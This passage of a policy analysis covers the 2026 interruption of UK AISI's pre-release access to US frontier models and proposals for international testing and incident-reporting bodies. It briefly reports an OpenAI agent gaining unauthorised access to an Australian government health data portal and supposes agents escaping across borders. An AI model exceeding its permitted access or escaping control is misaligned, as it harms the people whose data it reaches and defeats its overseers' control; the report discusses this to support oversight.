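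By then the US government had started to control who could use such models. That month it temporarily shut out foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through export restrictions. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* cited this as evidence of how quickly decisions abroad can affect Britain. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

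On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. Anthropic announced that all of these partners were US organisations. According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek news report, the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

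On 9 September the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* repeated the report and noted that the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier.

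The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, but he did not explain why Britain had been left out. He added that his staff were in daily contact with companies including Anthropic and still received some of the most capable models before release.

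De Zoete also wrote that the institute could test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", which may mean it does not need every update. But a security institute has an obvious reason to examine a model with relaxed safeguards, and only testing can show whether an update is a large step.

The committee also had difficulty getting information. In a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chair complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting. The letter concerned an inquiry into AI and the workforce and did not mention Mythos.

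### The American request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* gives Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with America's partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

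A British official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said it works closely with the US government and both companies.

The US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested before release a few weeks earlier. The US may have finished its own review of Astra first, or it may have applied the policy unevenly. If Politico was right, Britain had to wait for the US review to end, which is less severe than the "ban" in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. But access at that point may be worthless if the developer releases the model as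 soon as the US review ends.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC, also relying on the Telegraph, attributed the change to lobbying by Narayan.

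The next day, in a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had worked with the US and the developers for several weeks to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that Britain had lost that access. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1.

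| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 when it launched | Confirmed by de Zoete's letter and consistent with Anthropic's announcement |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back | Reported by Politico from unnamed sources, and confirmed to Bloomberg by an unnamed British official |
| The White House withdrew the request | Reported by the Telegraph |
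| Narayan's lobbying led to the reversal | Reported by the Telegraph. Narayan confirmed the talks but not their effect |
| UK AISI was testing new models by 12 October | Confirmed by Narayan, who named only Gemini 4 Argon |

Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, so Narayan's confirmation does not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies in the reported request, had resumed early access. The institute's December results show that it received GPT-6.2 Astra at some point, but the press account does not establish whether this was before the model's release. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* stated as fact that the Trump administration had blocked every testing body outside the US, which is more than ministers had confirmed.

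The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. If the interruption began when Mythos 5.1 launched, it lasted 40 days up to the Telegraph report. If the institute still had not received that model by then, its own gap was longer.

### Access that a third party can withdraw

UK AISI's agreements were with the developers, but a government that was not a party to them reportedly interrupted the tests. The tests could therefore stop without either side breaking its promise. A company that needs export permission and government contracts has strong reasons to comply with a White House request, even one with no legal force.

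Narayan seemed to accept this. He was confident that Britain could test the newest models, but said that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, a third of the £360 million that The Star had reported in May. The money can pay for staff and computers, but it would not solve the problem, because Anthropic may still have to wait for the US government.

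CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the US government now also approves the lists of organisations with early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary.

The US has a reasonable argument for going first. If a new model can find flaws in American systems, each additional organisation with early access increases the chance of a leak, and American agencies need time to fix them. But British utilities and hospitals may use the same software. When the US centre has stopped publishing, a delay in London can also leave the public without any government assessment of a model at its launch.

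A staggered schedule could satisfy both governments. Executive Order 14409 allows the US up to 30 days with a model. If the US used all 30 and the company then released the model immediately, Britain would have no time to test it before release. If British testers could join after the first ten days, they would have 20. The countries would need to agree on this in advance, and the US would have to publish at least the timetable of its review. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked for more, urging President Trump to publish the whole framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) linked the dispute over Mythos 5.1 to the same concern about secrecy.

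An institute can also ask developers to promise notice before they suspend access and, where the law allows, to disclose if a government requested the suspension. The institute would then know whether to negotiate with the company or with the company's government, although the promise would not itself restore access.

A law requiring developers to submit models before selling them in Britain would help less than it seems, because a company facing an American prohibition would still have to disobey one government or leave the British market. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead suggest that the institute reduce its dependence on early access by helping private testing firms meet common requirements and doing more research on how to verify compliance with AI rules. Both kinds of work would remain useful if early access were interrupted, though neither would show what an unreleased model can do.

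### Agreements between governments

The International Network gives institutes a place to compare methods, but it does not guarantee them access to models. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed to replace "safety" in the network's name with measurement, evaluation and science. The UK became Network Coordinator at the same time. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

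Measurement is easier to agree on than safety policy, because governments that disagree about regulation may still want to know how to count an agent's failures. The coordinator helps shape this work, but the department announced no power to make members, including the US, share results. If the press reports were correct, the Network's coordinating country spent part of September waiting for another member to finish with the models.

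Agreements between two countries can cover more sensitive material. In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed their partnership from May 2024. In a statement printed by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, they promise to share more information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also hold regular exchanges on advanced models, new risks and testing methods, and work on security standards that both countries can recognise.

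These channels suit the relay warning because they already have security-cleared staff and secure systems. The governments did not define which information counts as sensitive or set a deadline for sending it. They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. A country that receives secret intelligence also usually needs the sender's permission before passing it on. If the British warning relied on American information, the US government might be able to delay it too.

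The UK made a looser arrangement with Norway, which is not a member of the Network. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, issued after a meeting on 12 November, ministers agreed to explore sharing testing practice between UK AISI and AI Norway. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies would take part in work on cyber risks. The arrangement covers the first row of the table well but does not establish a right to logs or models.

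The US and China do not share intelligence as allies, but they need a channel because an agent that escapes in one country could attack systems in the other, where officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement is evidence that the two countries agreed to talk, but not that they have a working alarm system, and it is unclear whether either side has used the channel. A sensible first use would be a harmless exercise in which each side sends a test message at night and measures how long the other takes to find someone who understands it.

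### The Paris call

Both governments and companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026. BetaKit lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Signatories also promised to disclose the abilities, limits and risks of advanced models, follow common technical standards and report on how the models behave.

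The US and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. BetaKit's list of signatories included only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France. Britain was not on the list, but the call remains open to new signatories.

A shared test bed would benefit most from the promises on testing and warnings. But "some" independent testing could mean a month with a model whose safeguards are off, or an afternoon with the public version. It is also unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent testers, but the US government has made no commitment. If the White House again asked the companies to withhold a model from a foreign institute, they would have to choose between that request and the spirit of the Paris call.

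### One central body or a network of institutes

Some governments want to go further. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for stronger controls on advanced AI. Leaders from more than 30 countries signed it, calling for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and incident reporting. They also proposed exploring a new international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds. In the October letter on containment, scientists also called for an international body to receive reports of failures.

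The British case is a good argument for giving such an institution real powers. If developers had to submit models to an international body, a single government could not exclude an ally with a private request. Compulsory reporting would also spread warnings faster. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, but Australian officials did not disclose the breach until 23 September. A duty to report such incidents to a central body could have allowed other governments to search their own systems during those three months, provided that OpenAI or Australia had detected the breach early enough.

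Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports testing and reporting but doubts the need for a new central authority. He points out that the internet grew without a single organisation in charge. After the Morris worm disrupted many computers in 1988, security experts set up a coordination centre in the United States. Companies, universities and governments then formed their own response teams, and the centre did not become a world authority. In 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect these teams.

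He argues that AI needs the same combination of local knowledge and common procedures. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a risk involving language or public services that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss. Institutes would use shared standards, so that a test in London could be compared with one in Nairobi, and would earn accreditation before handling advanced models. The network is also more practical than a central body because many of the institutes already exist. A central body would have to find experts, computers, a host country and a safe way to hold every company's models.

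Supporters of a central body can reply that safety institutes do not control the models they test, whereas network security teams usually control the networks they defend. Most of these models come from a few companies in one country, so a single request from Washington could cut off every foreign institute's access at once. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and calls for "pathways to controlled model access". A voluntary network can design those pathways but cannot force a company or its government to open them.

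However, a central body would face much the same difficulty. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the US and China have not signed even the voluntary Paris call. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Without the US, the new body would have strong powers over countries that produce few models, but none over the companies that matter most. If it received no models, it might learn less than a small network that receives some.

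Proposals also differ on who should set the standards. According to CEPA, OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported a US standards body, and Japan leads a G7 project on AI safety. A US-led body would have the best chance of American cooperation, but it would do little to reassure governments that worry about depending on American decisions.

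Testing and reporting can happen in different places. A report of an escaped agent can omit the model's weights, the test questions and most of the logs, so governments give up much less by sending it to a central registry than by handing over a model. The United States and Britain are already moving towards national rules on incident reporting. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, and three days later Narayan announced plans to cover serious incidents and near misses in a British cybersecurity bill. If both countries used the same reporting form, a registry could start with their reports before any new treaty existed.

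Institutes could continue to do the tests, because they have the staff, software and local knowledge. Governments and developers could agree that institutes in at least two countries will test each major model before release, which would make it harder to withdraw access unnoticed. A government could still refuse, but the registry would record the missing test and the reason for it, so foreign institutes would learn of the refusal before the launch.
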